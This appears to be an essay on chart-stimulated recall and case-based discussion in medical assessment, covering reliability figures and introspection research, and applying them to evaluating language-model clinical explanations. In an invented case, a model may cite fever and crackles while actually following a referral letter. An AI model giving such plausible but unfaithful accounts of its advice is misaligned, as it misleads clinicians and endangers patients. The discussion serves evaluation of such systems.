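# Chart-stimulated recall and case-based discussion as tests of the reasoning behind AI decisions

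## How examiners question clinicians about their own cases

Chart-stimulated recall (CSR) is an oral assessment in which a clinician explains decisions made for a real patient, with that patient's record as the prompt. Case-based discussion (CbD) is the British form of CSR, a structured interview about a trainee's or doctor's own case. In both, an examiner who has already read the notes asks the doctor who treated the patient what they did and why. Regulators, specialty boards and training programmes use these interviews because written exams assess doctors' knowledge much better than they assess how doctors make decisions.

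People now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for clinical advice. An examiner could open the record of such an exchange and question the model about it in the same way, and it would probably answer more fluently than most trainees. The value of its answers as evidence is harder to judge, and depends partly on what examiners learn from interviewing a human, which is easiest to see in a single session.

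### One session, from the notes to the feedback

Brown, Holsgrove and Teeluckdharry (2011), in *Case-based discussion*, describe how British psychiatrists run the session. A few days beforehand, the trainee gives the assessor two sets of patient notes. Both patients must be recent, and the trainee must have contributed significantly to their care. The assessor reads the notes and chooses one case to discuss. Or they can agree to discuss a patient interview that the assessor has watched.

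Other schemes give the doctor less say in which cases are discussed. In American residency programmes, faculty usually pick the records, though learners sometimes do (Philibert, 2018, *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment*). At the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which licenses doctors in that Canadian province, an assessor reviews thirty charts and then discusses ten of them with the candidate in about two hours, or twelve minutes a chart. The interview form, CPSA's *Summative Assessment Chart Stimulated Recall Package*, tells the assessor to prefer charts that raised concerns, so the assessor is looking for problems in a way that a British trainer need not be.

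Next the assessor writes out the questions. Brown and colleagues concede that this can look obsessive at first, but they recommend preparing around three questions per case, preferably covering different items of the curriculum, such as the assessment of the patient's condition, teamwork or record-keeping. Without prepared questions, the two doctors start discussing the patient's problems instead of the trainee's decisions, or the assessor starts quizzing the trainee. The assessor's own expertise also influences the questions. *A Case for Caution* (Reddy, Endo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a breathless patient, where a cardiologist may steer the questions towards heart failure and a lung specialist towards emphysema.

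As well as preparing a list of questions, programmes should tell the learner the criteria in advance, according to the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which oversees American residency training. In its assessment guidebook, ACGME (2020) adds that assessors need training in why each question is asked and what responses to hope for.

On the day, the trainee has time to reread the notes, which stay available throughout the discussion. The assessor begins with a reminder of the case and, ideally, of the part of the curriculum under discussion, and then asks an open question. Brown and colleagues offer sample questions, including "What were your options? Which did you choose? Why did you choose this one?" for treatment, and "How do you justify your decision?" Others ask about the information the trainee had, the colleagues the trainee involved and the patient's point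 of view. The discussion covers only what the trainee did with this patient, and Brown and colleagues warn assessors against asking "What if …?"

The session takes 25 to 30 minutes, including about ten for feedback. Philibert advises assessors to name at most three strengths and three areas for improvement, and ACGME wants the conversation to cover what the learner will do differently.

Rating forms vary widely, from checklists with comment boxes to numerical scales. *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (Daniel, Rencic, Durning and colleagues, 2019) lists unscored sessions among the ordinary uses of CSR. The Alberta form has no scale either, only a space for the assessor to describe any concerns that remain after the discussion. Recording these concerns is sensible because it shows whether the candidate adequately answered the concerns raised by the chart.

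### What the notes leave out

Charts alone may not show an examiner how a doctor reasoned, because doctors write notes to look after patients, often in a hurry. Philibert observes that electronic records may concentrate on billing and leave out the reasoning, which happens "inside the learner's head". Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley (2017), in *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall*, looked at eight studies in which researchers, not examiners, had interviewed doctors about their charts. The interviews revealed clinical signs that nobody had written down, things the doctor knew about the patient from earlier years, pressure from patients for a particular treatment, and doctors' private opinions of the official guidelines.

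In one of the eight studies, Jennett and colleagues, working in Calgary in the 1990s, sent a person trained to play a patient to each of twenty family doctors, who had agreed to the visit without knowing who would come or with what complaint. A nurse then interviewed each doctor, using the resulting chart as the prompt. When the researchers compared the interviews with an audit of the charts, they found several influences on the doctors' choices, including social factors and the way the practice worked, only in the interviews. Only 6% of the invited doctors had agreed to take part, so the twenty were hardly typical. Still, one would expect charts to leave out some of the reasons for a decision, because doctors keep them for other purposes.

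Sinnott and colleagues suggest that the chart helps doctors remember a case because people recall an event better when they have in front of them the information they had at the time. The chart also keeps the discussion on specific cases. In some of the studies, doctors began by describing in general terms what stopped them from following a guideline. When they went on to discuss actual patients, those obstacles were often missing, and others, such as forgetfulness, came up for the first time.

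CSR also differs in this way from two older kinds of examination. In a viva, an oral test of knowledge, the examiner might ask for the causes of breathlessness, which the doctor could list without referring to a patient. In an examination with simulated patients, actors present a scripted complaint and the examiner watches how the candidate handles it. Every candidate can meet the same patient, so the comparison is fair, but candidates know they are being examined.

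Brown and colleagues place the methods on Miller's pyramid, which ranks clinical tests from "knows" at the bottom, through "knows how" and "shows how", to "does", meaning what the doctor does at work. They put simulated patients at "shows how" and case-based discussion at "does". The placement of case-based discussion seems slightly generous, because the assessor has the notes and the doctor's account of the decision but has not seen the doctor do anything, unless the discussion follows an observed interview.

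### Origins, and the boards that examine surgeons on their own patients

Accounts differ on where the method began. Sinnott and colleagues trace it to the recertification of emergency physicians, in which specialists already in practice are periodically re-examined. In *Defining the effect and mediators of two knowledge translation strategies* (2006), MacDermid, Solomon and colleagues write that it originated at their own university, McMaster, in Ontario. Brown and colleagues name only Canada and the USA.

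The record is clearer for the emergency physicians. Their American board, ABEM, required recertification from its founding in 1979, according to *A Narrative Review of the Development and Outcomes of ABMS Member Board Continuing Certification Programs* (2024), so it needed a way to test doctors who had finished training. ABEM's bibliography lists a 1984 article by R. R. Huang whose title presents chart-stimulated recall (CSR) as "a new approach". A chapter on a field trial of several recertification methods followed in 1987, and a final research report in 1988. According to its own timeline, ABEM offered recertification in 1989. ACGME dates the evidence earlier, crediting the board with having shown by 1982 that well-designed CSR could support certification decisions. But no title in the bibliography from before 1984 names the method, so "the early 1980s" is about as exact a date as the record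 supports.

Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, adapted the North American work for its assessments of doctors' performance. Case-based discussion then became a standard part of specialty training and of the foundation programme, the first stage of training after medical school. The Royal College of Psychiatrists has used it since 2007.

Reddy and colleagues report that in the United States, by contrast, the use of CSR for certifying doctors has shrunk because it is expensive, takes time and needs experienced assessors; Americans now use it mainly with trainees. According to *Simulation Curriculum Improves Emergency Medicine Resident Preparedness*, emergency medicine's long-standing oral examination consisted of seven interviews about set scenarios, and a new certifying exam replaces it in 2026.

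Some American boards still examine candidates on their own patients, and the American Board of Orthopaedic Surgery (ABOS) is the strictest. Candidates list every operation they performed as primary surgeon in the first six months of the previous year, and the board picks twelve. The examination lasts two hours, split into four 30-minute periods with two examiners each, according to ABOS's *Case Lists*.

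Candidates in this year's exam may not drop a case or change the order of their cases (ABOS, 2026). They must upload the note that records the decision to operate, the consent form, the operative note and any notes about complications. They can't change the files after finalising them in June, and they may not use any other material to present their cases. Each pair of examiners hears three cases. The board advises candidates choosing spinal images to imagine themselves as examiners and upload what they would want to see to test someone's "thought processes and techniques".

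The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology (ABOG) also questions candidates from their case lists, but its examiners can depart further from the actual cases. According to the instructions in ABOG's *Case List*, some questions will be about the care of the actual patients and others will change details about the patient. A candidate who lists a 48-year-old woman with an adnexal mass (a growth near the ovary) may be asked whether the treatment would have differed had she been 18 or 78. ABOG says the examination is meant to evaluate a candidate's "approach to, and rationale for" clinical care.

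### Two things an answer to "why?" can show

A request for the "rationale" behind a doctor's decision is ambiguous. The doctor may offer a justification, meaning reasons that would support the decision whether or not they produced it, or a causal account of what actually produced it. The same words can serve as either. "He had a fever" may be a good reason to prescribe antibiotics, and it may also be why the doctor prescribed them, but it can be a good reason even if the doctor prescribed them for a different one.

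Examiners ask clinicians both to justify their decisions and to explain what caused them, without always separating the two. "How do you justify your decision?" is plainly a request for a justification. A question on the Alberta form is closer to a request for causes: "What specific features led you to manage this patient's complaint as you did?" "Why did you choose this one?" could be either, so the trainee decides which to give, perhaps without noticing the choice. Brown and colleagues refer to both. They define professional judgement as the ability to make "holistic, balanced and justifiable decisions", and they also describe the interview as exploring why a psychiatrist took a particular course of action at a particular time.

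An assessor can often accept this ambiguity with a trainee, because the assessor mostly wants to know whether the doctor can reason soundly about a patient. A good justification is some evidence of that even if the doctor acted on a hunch, but it is weaker evidence of what the doctor will do on the next busy shift. One pitfall of the method, according to Sinnott and colleagues, is that doctors who cannot remember what they were thinking construct sensible explanations after the fact.

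The distinction is harder to ignore with a language model, which is a program that developers have fitted to a very large body of text so that it can compute what is likely to come next in any given text. It produces an answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. When the model gives clinical advice, that text includes whatever the user has supplied, such as the patient's notes, a letter or a question.

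Many current models write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If a user later asks the model to explain its answer, it writes an after-the-fact explanation. The trace may or may not affect the answer, but the explanation is written too late to have affected it.

Either text may be wrong about what produced the advice. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility is easier to judge, since a reader needs only the explanation and some medical knowledge. To judge faithfulness, the reader would need to know independently how the model reached its answer, because that is what the explanation claims to describe.

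### An invented case

Suppose a 71-year-old man arrives at a hospital short of breath, with a referral letter that says "likely chest infection". A language model is given the letter and the hospital's notes, and it recommends discharging him with antibiotics. Its stated reasons are fever and crackles in the lungs, both recorded in the notes. An examiner wants to know whether the recommendation depended on those findings or on the letter.

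The answer is a respectable justification, since a doctor would expect fever and crackles with a chest infection. Crackles also occur in heart failure, so a careful examiner might ask about that, and about what else the notes contained, before agreeing to send a breathless man of 71 home. These are medical questions, and the examiner can discuss them without knowing anything about how the model works.

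The model's advice could have come about in several ways. The findings may have produced it, with the letter making no difference. The letter may have decided it, with fever and crackles appearing in the explanation because explanations of chest infections usually mention them. Either the findings or the letter might have been enough alone. Or the letter may have changed how the model interpreted the findings, so that the crackles counted towards infection when they would otherwise have suggested a possible heart problem. The model could give the same explanation about fever and crackles in all four situations, and it would be equally plausible each time but unfaithful in some of them. The faithful explanation might be "the letter said so", even though nobody would be impressed by that as a reason.

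If this patient does have an infection, it may not matter to him whether the system relied on the findings or on the letter. It would matter to a second man of the same age, also breathless and with the same words in his letter, but with swollen ankles, no fever, and crackles caused by a failing heart. A system that relied on the findings might advise something else for him, but one that relied on the letter would send him home with antibiotics.

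## How reliably the interview measures clinicians

When an examiner questions a doctor about a chart, the answers usually contain more than the chart. The examiner's rating may still be a poor measure of the doctor, because another examiner might have rated the same discussion differently, and the same examiner might have rated the doctor differently after discussing another patient. Studies of clinicians give a fair idea of how large these problems are and how many interviews are needed to compensate for them.

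### What the interview adds to the chart

Quebec law requires the medical licensing authority to assess practising doctors whether or not they volunteer. In *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts*, Goulet, Jacques and colleagues (2007) examined what an interview adds to a reading of the charts. They drew 25 family physicians at random from a pool of about 300, and then 25 to 40 of each doctor's charts. They compared ratings from the chart alone with ratings from the chart and a CSR interview together. The ratings matched in 81% of cases for diagnostic accuracy, 75% for chart keeping, 74% for the treatment plan and 69% for clinical investigation.

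Ratings of investigation may have changed most because a chart lists the tests a doctor ordered but rarely explains why the doctor left others out. It is more puzzling that a quarter of the ratings for chart keeping changed, since an interview can't alter what is already in the notes. Perhaps the interviews exposed omissions that nobody could have spotted by reading the chart. Some of the difference could also be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same chart the same rating twice.

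There was certainly inconsistency between reviewers who had only the charts. Goulet and colleagues put their agreement at a kappa of 0.44 to 0.56. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 charts and each rates 80 of them acceptable. If they had handed out those ratings at random, they would both have said "acceptable" about 64 times and "unacceptable" about 4 times, so they would have agreed on 68 charts without reading any. Kappa is the agreement they achieve beyond luck, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond it:

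kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers actually agree on 84 charts, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Goulet and colleagues call their kappa values moderate, and the example shows that a moderate kappa can accompany a high percentage of agreement.

The percentages for charts with and without interviews do not account for chance agreement. In the invented example, 75% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.22. The kappa for the Quebec data would depend on how many ratings were favourable, so the interview may have changed the assessors' opinions more than "75%" suggests.

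Goulet and colleagues conclude that chart review alone appears to miss important information about the quality of care. This is reasonable, especially since researchers who interviewed doctors about their charts kept finding influences that nobody had written down. But the comparison shows only that interviews change ratings, and we would need an independent measure of the quality of the care to tell whether the new ratings are more accurate.

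### How many interviews it takes

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the people assessed. Suppose the doctors in a training programme differ in ability, and call the variance this produces in their scores D. Harsh examiners, easy patients and bad nights' sleep produce some more, which we can call E. The reliability of one rating, r, is then D / (D + E). Averaging several ratings leaves D as it was, but the accidents partly cancel out. With n independent ratings, E shrinks to E/n, and a little algebra gives the reliability of the average:

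r(n) = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

The largest dataset for testing this comes from anaesthetists. *The reliability of a portfolio of workplace-based assessments in anesthesia training* (Castanelli, Moonen-van Loon and colleagues, 2019) analysed 11,125 case-based discussions from Australia and New Zealand, in which 2,895 assessors rated 1,411 trainees. Differences between trainees accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from other sources, including which assessor and which patient the trainee got.

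A single discussion therefore has a reliability of about 0.25. The formula then gives 0.70 for seven discussions and 0.80 for twelve, the same figures Castanelli and colleagues report. They accept 0.70 for interim decisions about a trainee's progress, but want 0.80 for final decisions, such as whether the trainee moves to the next stage, because the stakes are higher.

One way to need fewer interviews is to make each rating more reliable. In *Good questions, good answers*, Crossley, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reworded the rating scales of British workplace assessments in terms that clinicians use, such as how independently a doctor can work. The number of assessors needed for a reliability of 0.70 fell from eight to three.

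Turning the formula round shows how much better a single rating must have become. If n ratings are needed to reach a reliability of R, then:

r = R / (n − (n − 1)·R)

The reliability of a single rating, r, was 0.70 / (8 − 7 × 0.70), or about 0.23, with the old scales and 0.70 / (3 − 2 × 0.70), or about 0.44, with the new ones. Both figures are slight underestimates, because the number of assessors is rounded up to a whole number, which may give a reliability a little above 0.70. Changing the wording on the form nearly doubled the reliability of a rating, with no change to the doctors or their patients.

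The table applies the formula to all three starting values.

| Ratings averaged | Crossley and colleagues, old scales (r = 0.23) | Castanelli and colleagues (r = 0.25) | Crossley and colleagues, new scales (r = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

*Critical Analysis of Case Based Discussions* (Williamson and Osborne, 2012) reports that British surgical trainees had to complete six case-based discussions a year. Six discussions would fall short of a reliability of 0.70 on the older scales but would pass 0.80 on the new ones. Davies, Archer and colleagues (2009) evaluated the first year of assessments in Britain's foundation programme and arrived at a similar number of cases needed, four to eight.

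None of these values of r is a fixed property of the interview. The anaesthetists' assessors rated how much help a trainee needed from them to explain and justify the management of the case. This resembles the new British scales, but its reliability was much closer to that of the old ones. The value also depends on who is being compared. Castanelli and colleagues pooled trainees from every stage of a five-year programme, and senior trainees presumably need less help, so some of the 25% may reflect seniority. Among trainees who are all about to qualify, D would be smaller and the same interview would be less reliable.

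The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. They aren't if one assessor conducts all of a trainee's interviews, because a harsh assessor is harsh every time. Castanelli and colleagues point out that the assumption also fails because each discussion ends with feedback, which is supposed to make the trainee better at the next one.

This may be why reviewers describe the evidence so differently. Sinnott and colleagues call the validity and reliability of CSR "proven" in assessment, while Lang (2019), in *Chart Stimulated Recall*, writes that the number of encounters needed for high-stakes decisions is "unknown". Lang's description is safer for CSR in general because the forms and questions vary so much between programmes. The anaesthetists' figures are good evidence about their own form of case-based discussion. They also suggest that some common practice is optimistic about how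 few cases are enough. Sinnott and colleagues mention two studies of cancer screening in which researchers considered three to five charts enough to assess a doctor's decision-making. If those interviews were as reliable as the anaesthetists', that many charts would give a reliability between 0.50 and 0.63.

### How precise one doctor's score is

A reliability coefficient describes how well scores separate the doctors in a group, but an examiner deciding whether to let one doctor practise needs to know how far that doctor's score might be from the right one. The usual measure of this is the standard error of measurement, which is roughly how much a doctor's average score would vary if other assessors repeated the exercise with other patients.

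Nair, Moonen-van Loon and colleagues (2017), in *Composite reliability of workplace-based assessment of international medical graduates*, used this measure in an Australian programme for doctors who had qualified abroad. The programme replaced the clinical part of the national examination. Over five years, 142 doctors from 28 countries completed 970 case-based discussions, along with other assessments. The assessors had trained to apply the scale in the same way, and each doctor had to be assessed by at least six of them.

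The scale had nine points, with 1 to 3 meaning unsatisfactory, 4 to 6 satisfactory and 7 to 9 superior. Nair and colleagues wanted to be 95% confident of a doctor's score to within half a point. That requires a standard error of at most 0.26 (half a point divided by 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence). Each doctor would have needed 32 case-based discussions to reach that with case-based discussions alone, but the programme required five.

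The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of discussions, so one can calculate it for fewer discussions from the figure for 32. It must be nearly 1.5 points for a single discussion and about 0.66 for the average of five. A doctor who averages 5 over five discussions therefore has a 95% range of about 3.7 to 6.3, which extends below the satisfactory band. A doctor who averages 7, also over five discussions, has a range of 5.7 to 8.3 and is plainly satisfactory.

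Five interviews can therefore be plenty for a strong doctor but too few for a borderline one, and examiners most need help with borderline doctors. Castanelli and colleagues asked for twelve discussions and Nair and colleagues for 32, but these figures don't contradict each other because the two groups needed different levels of precision. Castanelli and colleagues wanted to put trainees in roughly the right order, whereas Nair and colleagues wanted each doctor's score to be nearly exact.

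### Early attempts to show that the scores mean something

Scores can be consistent without having much to do with clinical ability. One way to check is to test doctors whose ability is already in question alongside doctors whose ability is not in doubt. Norman, Davis and colleagues did this in Ontario in *Competency assessment of primary care physicians as part of a peer review program* (1993). They tested 26 doctors drawn at random from the Hamilton area, 20 volunteers, and 37 doctors whom the licensing body had referred after a disciplinary hearing or a peer review. All of them took five tests: CSR, consultations with actors playing patients, a structured oral examination, a circuit of short practical stations and a multiple-choice paper.

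Every test distinguished between the groups, with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.91, so the reliability of CSR was at least 0.73, which is respectable. But more than a third of the doctors were included because someone had already found cause for concern. Mixing them with other doctors spreads out the scores, which makes any test look more reliable than it would among ordinary doctors, just as pooling junior and senior trainees does. Distinguishing a doctor with a disciplinary record from one picked at random is also easier than most of the decisions examiners face.

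Much of the early research on American emergency physicians concerned a different kind of test, so it is less useful here than its reputation suggests. J. L. Maatsch led several of the studies in the bibliography of ABEM, the emergency physicians' board. Reviewers still cite his 1981 article when discussing chart-stimulated recall, but it dealt with examiners' ratings of simulated encounters. Lindenfeld analysed a field test of the same certifying examination, in which 36 physicians eligible for certification, 36 second-year residents and 22 medical students answered 199 multiple-choice questions and managed four simulated patients.

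Charts make it harder to compare a student with a specialist, because specialists tend to see harder patients. In British case-based discussion, assessors rate trainees against the standard for their stage of training, so, as Williamson and Osborne observe, a novice can receive the same mark as an expert who is much better. An experiment testing whether marks rise with experience might therefore find no increase, even if every assessor had judged perfectly.

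Williamson and Osborne also place the interview at "shows how" on Miller's pyramid, rather than at "does", because people behave differently when they know someone is assessing them. The treatment in the chart was real, but the clinician is performing for the assessor when explaining it.

### Errors that more interviews do not remove

Reddy and colleagues use a framework from the psychologist Samuel Messick to sort the threats to CSR into two groups. An assessment may sample too little of what it is meant to measure, or something irrelevant may raise or lower the scores. For deciding how many interviews to hold, this distinction matters less than whether an error changes from one interview to the next, because only errors that change tend to cancel out.

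Several of the threats mostly add random error. Examiners base their follow-up questions on earlier answers, so two candidates with similar charts may face quite different interviews. Either party may misunderstand a question. The candidate may have just come off a night shift, or may have seen the patient too long ago to remember the details. (Even doctors who remember a case well can be wrong about their reasons.) An examiner may know too little about the condition, or may mark answers by how closely they match the examiner's own reasoning. With enough interviews and enough different examiners, these random errors should roughly balance out for each doctor.

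Other errors recur whenever the same doctor is interviewed. A doctor who always brings easy cases will always look good. One who writes poor notes will keep being asked about them, and Reddy and colleagues warn that the interview can then become a test of record-keeping. A resident working in a second language may answer slowly every time, and each examiner may mistake the pause for weak reasoning. Fluent speakers may seem to reason better than they do. If examiners share a prejudice about a candidate's age, sex or race, its effect on the scores will recur too.

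Recurring errors are unfair, and they also make reliability harder to interpret. They make some doctors score consistently higher than others, so a researcher who calculates reliability from the scores can't tell these errors apart from real differences in ability, and they are counted in D instead of E. If every examiner marked down hesitant speakers by the same amount, the interview could look more reliable as a result.

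Training may help with some of this. Williamson and Osborne report that assessors without formal training tend to give more generous scores, and Davies and colleagues found that only a third of the foundation programme's assessors had received face-to-face training. When only some assessors are trained, a trainee's mark depends partly on who assesses them. Reddy and colleagues want examiners trained both to run the interview and to choose the cases, and suggest planning the selection so that the cases cover the range of problems the doctor should be able to manage.

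They also call for research on standard prompts. These would make interviews more alike, but they would also limit the examiner's freedom to pursue an odd answer, which is the point of having an examiner in the room. The right balance is hard to find, and the evidence so far doesn't show where it is.

More interviews would average out some errors, but programmes have limited time for them. Reddy and colleagues calculate that an average American internal medicine programme, with 64 residents, would spend about 64 hours a year giving each resident three 20-minute interviews, not counting preparation or feedback. If reliability rose with the number of interviews as it did for the anaesthetists, three interviews would have a reliability of about 0.50, and the programme would need twelve per resident to reach 0.80. Lang estimates that each interview takes 25 to 35 minutes of the examiner's time,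 including preparation and feedback, so twelve for every resident would take about 320 to 450 hours.

### The interview as one measure among several

Reddy and colleagues conclude that these threats rule out CSR as the only measure in a high-stakes decision. *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment* is a little more open to high-stakes use, provided that programmes first address the number and choice of cases and the training of raters. Neither article recommends abandoning the interview. Reddy and colleagues defend it as a source of evidence about clinical decision-making that other methods may miss, and as a chance for residents to think through a case with an experienced clinician, away from the pressure of the ward. They want the committees that review residents' progress to use it alongside other assessments.

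Regulators have combined the interview with other checks for some time. *Performance assessment. Family physicians in Montreal meet the mark!* (Goulet, Jacques and colleagues, 2002) describes an assessment of a representative group of family doctors that combined the interviews with inspections of the doctors' offices and a review of their records by other doctors.

The figures support combining methods, though they differ on how much the interview contributes. In the Australian programme for doctors from abroad, each doctor had five case-based discussions and twelve sessions in which an assessor watched the doctor with a patient. Together these gave a standard error of 0.35, above Nair and colleagues' limit of 0.26. Adding ratings from six of the doctor's colleagues reduced the error to 0.24. To reach a reliability of 0.80 as well, the programme needed ten discussions, twelve observed sessions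 and ratings from eighteen of the doctor's colleagues, with those ratings making up 72% of the final score and the discussions 14%.

The anaesthetists' discussions did better. Castanelli and colleagues could reach a reliability of 0.80 with fifteen assessments of four types, including eight case-based discussions that carried 65% of the weight. Differences between trainees accounted for 25% of the variation in discussion scores, compared with 19% when assessors watched a trainee treat a patient and 10% when they watched a technical procedure. The figure for ratings from colleagues was 37%, but each of those ratings pooled the opinions of several people, and colleagues may tire of giving them.

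Castanelli and colleagues advise against dropping the observed procedures altogether, although on those numbers a programme could save effort by doing so. The scores would become more reliable, but nobody would have checked whether the trainees could do the procedures.

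## How far clinicians' accounts reveal what moved them

A doctor could give twelve examiners the same explanation and get the same mark from each without anyone knowing whether the explanation was true. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people can say what led them to a decision. They have mostly studied students and shoppers, and occasionally doctors. Their findings matter for judging AI systems, because it would be unfair to hold a model's explanations to a standard that people don't meet.

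### Reasons that come from common theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause among the circumstances, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than by recalling how they made it. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be applying a common belief about why people enjoy parties. He may well be right, but a stranger could have given the same explanation.

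In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, interviewers posing as market researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that position had made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly, but embarrassment doesn't explain why people believed they could see a difference in quality.

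In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

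Some of those students may have been right. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the cues made the difference for only about half of the 20% who gave it. The experiment shows that the cues influenced some students, but not which ones.

Nisbett and Wilson's stronger argument comes from comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence them.

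For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the five facts, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders' were similar.

Introspective access is the ability to report one's own internal states better than an outsider could infer them. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct explanation shows such access only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is a demanding test for a doctor. If a doctor says that fever and crackles led them to prescribe antibiotics, a colleague who had only read the chart would probably have guessed the same.

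The results are less decisive than they look. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so by the usual approximation a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The averages also hide any readers who knew what had influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

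Nisbett and Wilson allow that people can be accurate about what influenced their judgements, especially when they have been taught what should influence them and get regular feedback on whether they are following that teaching. They found some evidence of this among clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose accounts of how they weighed information at least partly matched their judgements. But they suspect that these experts were remembering the rules they had learned, and could have given the same accounts before seeing any cases.

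### What people can report from memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people working on a problem hold the few items they are attending to in short-term memory and can report them directly. Some of these items pass into long-term memory, where people may or may not find them later. People can only infer what they never attended to, because it never entered either memory.

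On this model, reports are most trustworthy when people think aloud as they work, and next most trustworthy when they report immediately afterwards. Asking people later for their reasons is riskier because they may never have attended to those reasons, and they can give a sensible answer without trying to remember anything.

Ericsson and Simon support this with experiments in which people sorted cards and said on each trial what rule they were using. In a 1963 study by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Card sorting is much simpler than medicine, and people who have just announced a rule have an obvious reason to follow it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that what people say about their thinking has little to do with what they do.

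The two sides also disagree about an experiment Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, and only after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen a useless hint, and they credited that one instead.

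Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that people don't know what helped them. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who didn't mention the hint remembered the solution arriving all at once, whereas everyone who remembered more than one step did mention it. This suggests that people can report an influence when they remember some of the thinking between it and the solution, but it doesn't show that they can when the solution comes to them all at once.

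Experienced doctors may often be in that position. According to Ericsson and Simon, practice makes a mental process faster and more automatic, so its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describes how doctors come to recognise patterns of disease without conscious reasoning. He writes that chart-stimulated recall probes for "recall of the reasoning process", but a doctor who recognised the disease at once may have little reasoning to recall. A trainee who worked through the possibilities one by one could have more to report than a specialist who made a better decision.

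CSR collects the riskier kind of report, since the examiner asks for reasons after the event, and the delay varies a lot. In three of the eight research studies that Sinnott and colleagues reviewed, doctors discussed patients they had seen within the previous two days. In another, the visits were from the previous two weeks, and the researchers still had to leave out several charts because the doctors couldn't remember whether they had discussed cancer screening. Another group of researchers used charts from the past year. Surgeons taking the American orthopaedic board's examination must explain operations they performed at least a year earlier. Nisbett and Wilson would expect explanations to become more stereotyped as the delay grows, because people forget the details and rely more on their theories.

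The chart may jog the doctor's memory, but it also contains enough information to construct an explanation without remembering the decision. If the notes list fever and crackles, and the doctor gives these as the reasons, the examiner can't easily tell whether the doctor is remembering the decision or reading the notes.

The wording of a question somewhat affects how much the answer reveals about a doctor's thinking. Ericsson and Simon compare three kinds of evidence that someone had a particular step in mind. The weakest is a "yes" to a question that names the step. It is better if the person names the step in reply to a general question, and best if they bring it up unprompted. So "Did you consider heart failure?" is a poor way to find out what a doctor was thinking, although it may be a good test of whether the doctor knows that heart failure causes crackles. "What else did you consider?"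 is more informative, and an examiner learns most if the doctor mentions heart failure while describing the consultation.

Examiners could avoid relying on doctors' memory by having them think aloud as they treat patients. Sinnott and colleagues think this may give more valid information than CSR, but warn that it takes time, intrudes on the consultation and can interfere with the doctor's thinking.

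### Explaining a choice one did not make

People sometimes give reasons for decisions they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few trials, they used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People failed to notice most of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that the face they had actually chosen lacked.

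In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant describe the moment of choosing in detail. With this help, participants detected the swap in about 80% of cases. People seem to remember much more about a choice than they use when simply asked to explain it.

Detecting the swap is easier than knowing the cause of a preference. Someone can remember choosing the woman with short hair, and notice that the woman in the photograph has long hair, without knowing whether hair affected the choice. Guided interviewing clearly improves people's memory of what they chose and noticed, but it is less clear whether it helps them identify what influenced them.

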